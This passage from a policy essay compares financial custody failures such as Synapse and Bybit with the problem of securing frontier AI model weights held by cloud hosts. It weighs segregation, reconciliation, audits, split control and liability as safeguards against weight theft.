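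The bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks disagreed with Synapse's ledger and with one another about who held what. They paid out the money they attributed to customers, but some people received only a small fraction of their savings. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the gap because no bank had failed. In August 2025 the US consumer finance regulator sought a $1 penalty against Synapse that could make its victims eligible for a compensation fund.

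A bank that had kept its own record of each customer's balance could have found the discrepancy while it was small. In September 2024, regulators proposed requiring such records, with daily reconciliation. Comparing Synapse's ledger with a document derived from it would not have revealed the discrepancy, however often someone did it.

### Bybit: several approvals through the same software

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that needed several people's approval for each transfer. On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from that wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later.

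The signers approved the transfer themselves because it looked routine on their screens. The hackers had compromised Safe, which supplied the software the signers used, through one of its developers. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same display.

Bybit noticed almost immediately because the ether had left its wallet. By April, according to its chief executive, exchanges and investigators had frozen less than 4% of what was taken. Customers lost nothing because Bybit borrowed and bought enough ether to replace it.

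| Case | Device tested | Customers' assets missing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF Global, 2011 | Segregation | About $1.6 billion | Customers repaid in full by 2014 |
| FTX, 2022 | Separation of conflicting businesses | About $8 billion | Most creditors promised about 118% of their claims at November 2022 prices |
| Synapse, 2024 | Reconciliation | $65–96 million | Partial; some customers received very little |
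| Bybit, 2025 | Split control | About $1.5 billion | Under 4% frozen by April 2025; Bybit replaced the rest |

### Why a count can't reveal a copied model

Suppose a custodian's ledger shows that a customer owns 100 shares, but the vault holds 90. Anyone who counts them can see that ten are missing. The custodian can buy ten more, and the customer is no worse off.

Suppose a model owner's records show 100 authorized copies of its weights at a host, and a technician secretly makes another. A count still comes to 100, every file is intact, and the model works normally. If the technician hands back the extra copy, the owner gains nothing, because it already has the model and the technician may have kept another copy.

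Customers of MF Global, FTX, Synapse and Bybit discovered their losses because assets were missing. FTX collapsed after too many customers asked for their money in one week. If every model owner asked its hosts to return its weights on the same day, the hosts could return them all, including any that someone had stolen, because a thief can copy weights without removing them.

EU law's definition of loss would not cover such a theft. According to Better Regulation's *Article 100 Loss of a financial instrument held in custody*, one test is whether the fund's stated right of ownership has ceased to exist or never existed. The other tests are whether the fund has permanently lost its ownership or its ability to dispose of the instrument. A model owner whose weights leak loses secrecy but still owns the file and can still use it.

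Custody of weights is also harder to end than custody of securities. A broker's customer has a right to delivery of their securities and needs nothing more from the broker after receiving them. A model owner leaving a host wants every copy of the weights erased, but has no sure way to confirm that this has happened.

### Existing proposals for weights

A few researchers have applied parts of this approach to AI. Gekker and colleagues propose "hardware-enforced custody of weights", using the tamperproof module they ranked eighth among their priorities. They suggest countries could use it to verify one another's commitments about who can access a model and where it runs.

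*Proof of Retention*, a proposal on LessWrong, describes how a lab could show that it is keeping a promise to preserve an old model. The lab would register a digital fingerprint of the weights and periodically publish a mathematical proof that it still has the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. This is safer than depositing a copy with an outside firm because it creates no new copies. The proof would assure a shareholder that the asset is still there, but it can't show that nobody else has it.

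Neither proposal sets out a full custody regime for commercial hosts, and no regulator appears to have written one. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the financial rules and the four failures.

### Segregation

Segregation carries over fairly well if the separation is technical. The host can keep one owner's weights on dedicated machines, storage and network, run by staff who don't train the host's own models. MF Global shows why labeling an account as segregated isn't enough. The owner also needs to hold the decryption key, so that the host can't move the weights into its own business with an internal transfer.

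One custody rule excludes a broker's cash at an affiliated bank, however well run that bank is. By the same reasoning, a key management system (KMS) owned by the host or a related company should not count as protection against the host.

Segregation also protects customers from a custodian's creditors. Model owners need this protection because some hosts borrow heavily to buy chips. If such a host went bankrupt, a lender might seize servers with readable weights still on them. The contract could require lenders to acknowledge in writing that they have no claim on customers' data and must let the owner erase it before seizing the servers. A bank that holds a broker's reserve similarly gives up any claim on the money.

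Regulators could adapt the SEC's independence test almost line by line for hosts that train competing models. The host's own model developers would have no access to the hosting systems, report to different managers than the hosting staff, and stay out of buildings where a rival's weights run. The test would be hard to meet at the top, because Musk and Google's chief executive each supervise both businesses. An outside director or monitor could oversee the hosting side, but only if the company could not dismiss that person for refusing a request.

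### Reconciliation

Counting events carries over to weights, although counting files does not. The owner's KMS records each key release, and the host separately records each time a server loads the model. If the owner has 1,000 releases for the week and the host has 998 model loads, someone needs to explain the two extra releases. The same approach works for data leaving the building, staff entering it, and disks that the host has replaced and should have destroyed.

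The two records being compared must come from different sources. Synapse's banks depended on Synapse's ledger, and a model owner similarly depends on the host if it compares the host's monthly report with the host's own log. The owner's own key log provides a real second record, but a limited one, because a technician can copy a running server's memory without changing the count in either record.

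Crypto brokers can rely on the blockchain to reveal a stolen asset, but no public ledger records who is running a model. A tamperproof module would partly make up for this. If the weights had never existed in usable form outside 100 sealed modules, the owner could count the modules, inspect their seals, and treat a missing one as a possible theft. Chipmakers would first have to build such a module, and the owner would have to account for every copy made before the weights went into it.

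### Independent examination

This is probably the easiest device to adopt, because it needs no new technology. An examiner could arrive at a data center on a date it chooses, compare the list of people with access against badge records, and open some servers to look for added hardware. NCC Group's review of AWS, by contrast, relied on documents and interviews with AWS engineers.

An examiner of weights would test whether the host's controls work. The yearly report on a custodian's internal controls is therefore a better model than the surprise count, in which an accountant verifies that the assets exist.

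The examiners also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests the PCAOB as a possible template for supervising the auditors of AI companies. It also borrows the term "reasonable assurance" from financial auditing, where it means more confidence than a limited review provides, and proposes two higher levels. A body like the PCAOB could set requirements for hosts as well as labs.

The reporting duties may be as valuable as the inspection. An accountant who finds a discrepancy must tell the SEC, even if the client objects, whereas most security assessors report to the company that pays them. An examiner of hosts would need the right to report problems directly to the model owner and a public authority, and a duty to explain a sudden resignation. The examiner would also be another outsider with access, so the owner should let it inspect the machines but not read the weights.

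### Split control

Dividing control between organizations has already worked in a small trial. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a model supplied by Anthropic. The model and the institute's biology questions went into a secure enclave run with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit. Each side could approve or deny every computation, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The test took under two hours, but the method still had to be scaled up for the largest models.

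A commercial service answers too many prompts for two companies to approve each one. They could realistically share control over rarer events, such as a new version of the loader, a change to the limit on outgoing data, or a repair that requires opening a server. After each approval, the system would run on its own.

Bybit's experience suggests that the owner and the host should not use the same tool to view the request. If both approve a software update on a screen that the host supplies, the owner's approval adds little. The owner should build the update itself from the source code and compare the results, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for the loader, so that the two signers have separate sources of information.

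Split control is also weaker for weights because copying them needs no separate approval. Once both companies have approved an ordinary server start, a thief can copy the weights from memory. Stealing ether requires a transfer, which is the act that the signatures control.

### Strict liability

The duty to return an identical asset is useless for a stolen model, because a host can't restore secrecy by buying a replacement, as Bybit did with ether. The alternative is to pay "the corresponding amount", which is hard to set because weights have no market price. Their value to the owner might be the training cost, years of lost sales, or its whole lead over competitors.

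A depositary's liability is roughly limited to the value of the assets it holds, and it can insure against that risk or charge for it. A host that accepted unlimited liability for a frontier model could be risking its survival for a rental fee, so most would refuse or insist on a cap. A fixed sum agreed in advance would be more realistic. It would only partly compensate the owner, but a large enough sum would give the host a reason to pay for better controls.

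The rule most worth copying from depositary liability is that the depositary has to prove it was not at fault. Under ordinary trade-secret law, Anthropic would have to prove that SpaceX took its weights, using records that SpaceX mostly holds. A contract could instead presume the host responsible if weights leaked from its machines and it could not produce complete logs. Such a clause would have counted against Microsoft, which no longer had the logs to show how hackers got its signing key in 2023.

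Even then, the owner would have to show which host the weights came from. Claude runs on machines belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and if their files were identical, the owner couldn't tell from a leaked copy which host it came from. The owner could try giving each host a copy with tiny, harmless differences, so that a leaked file could be matched to its host. A thief who knew about the differences might be able to obscure them, and the method would help only if the owner could examine the stolen copy.
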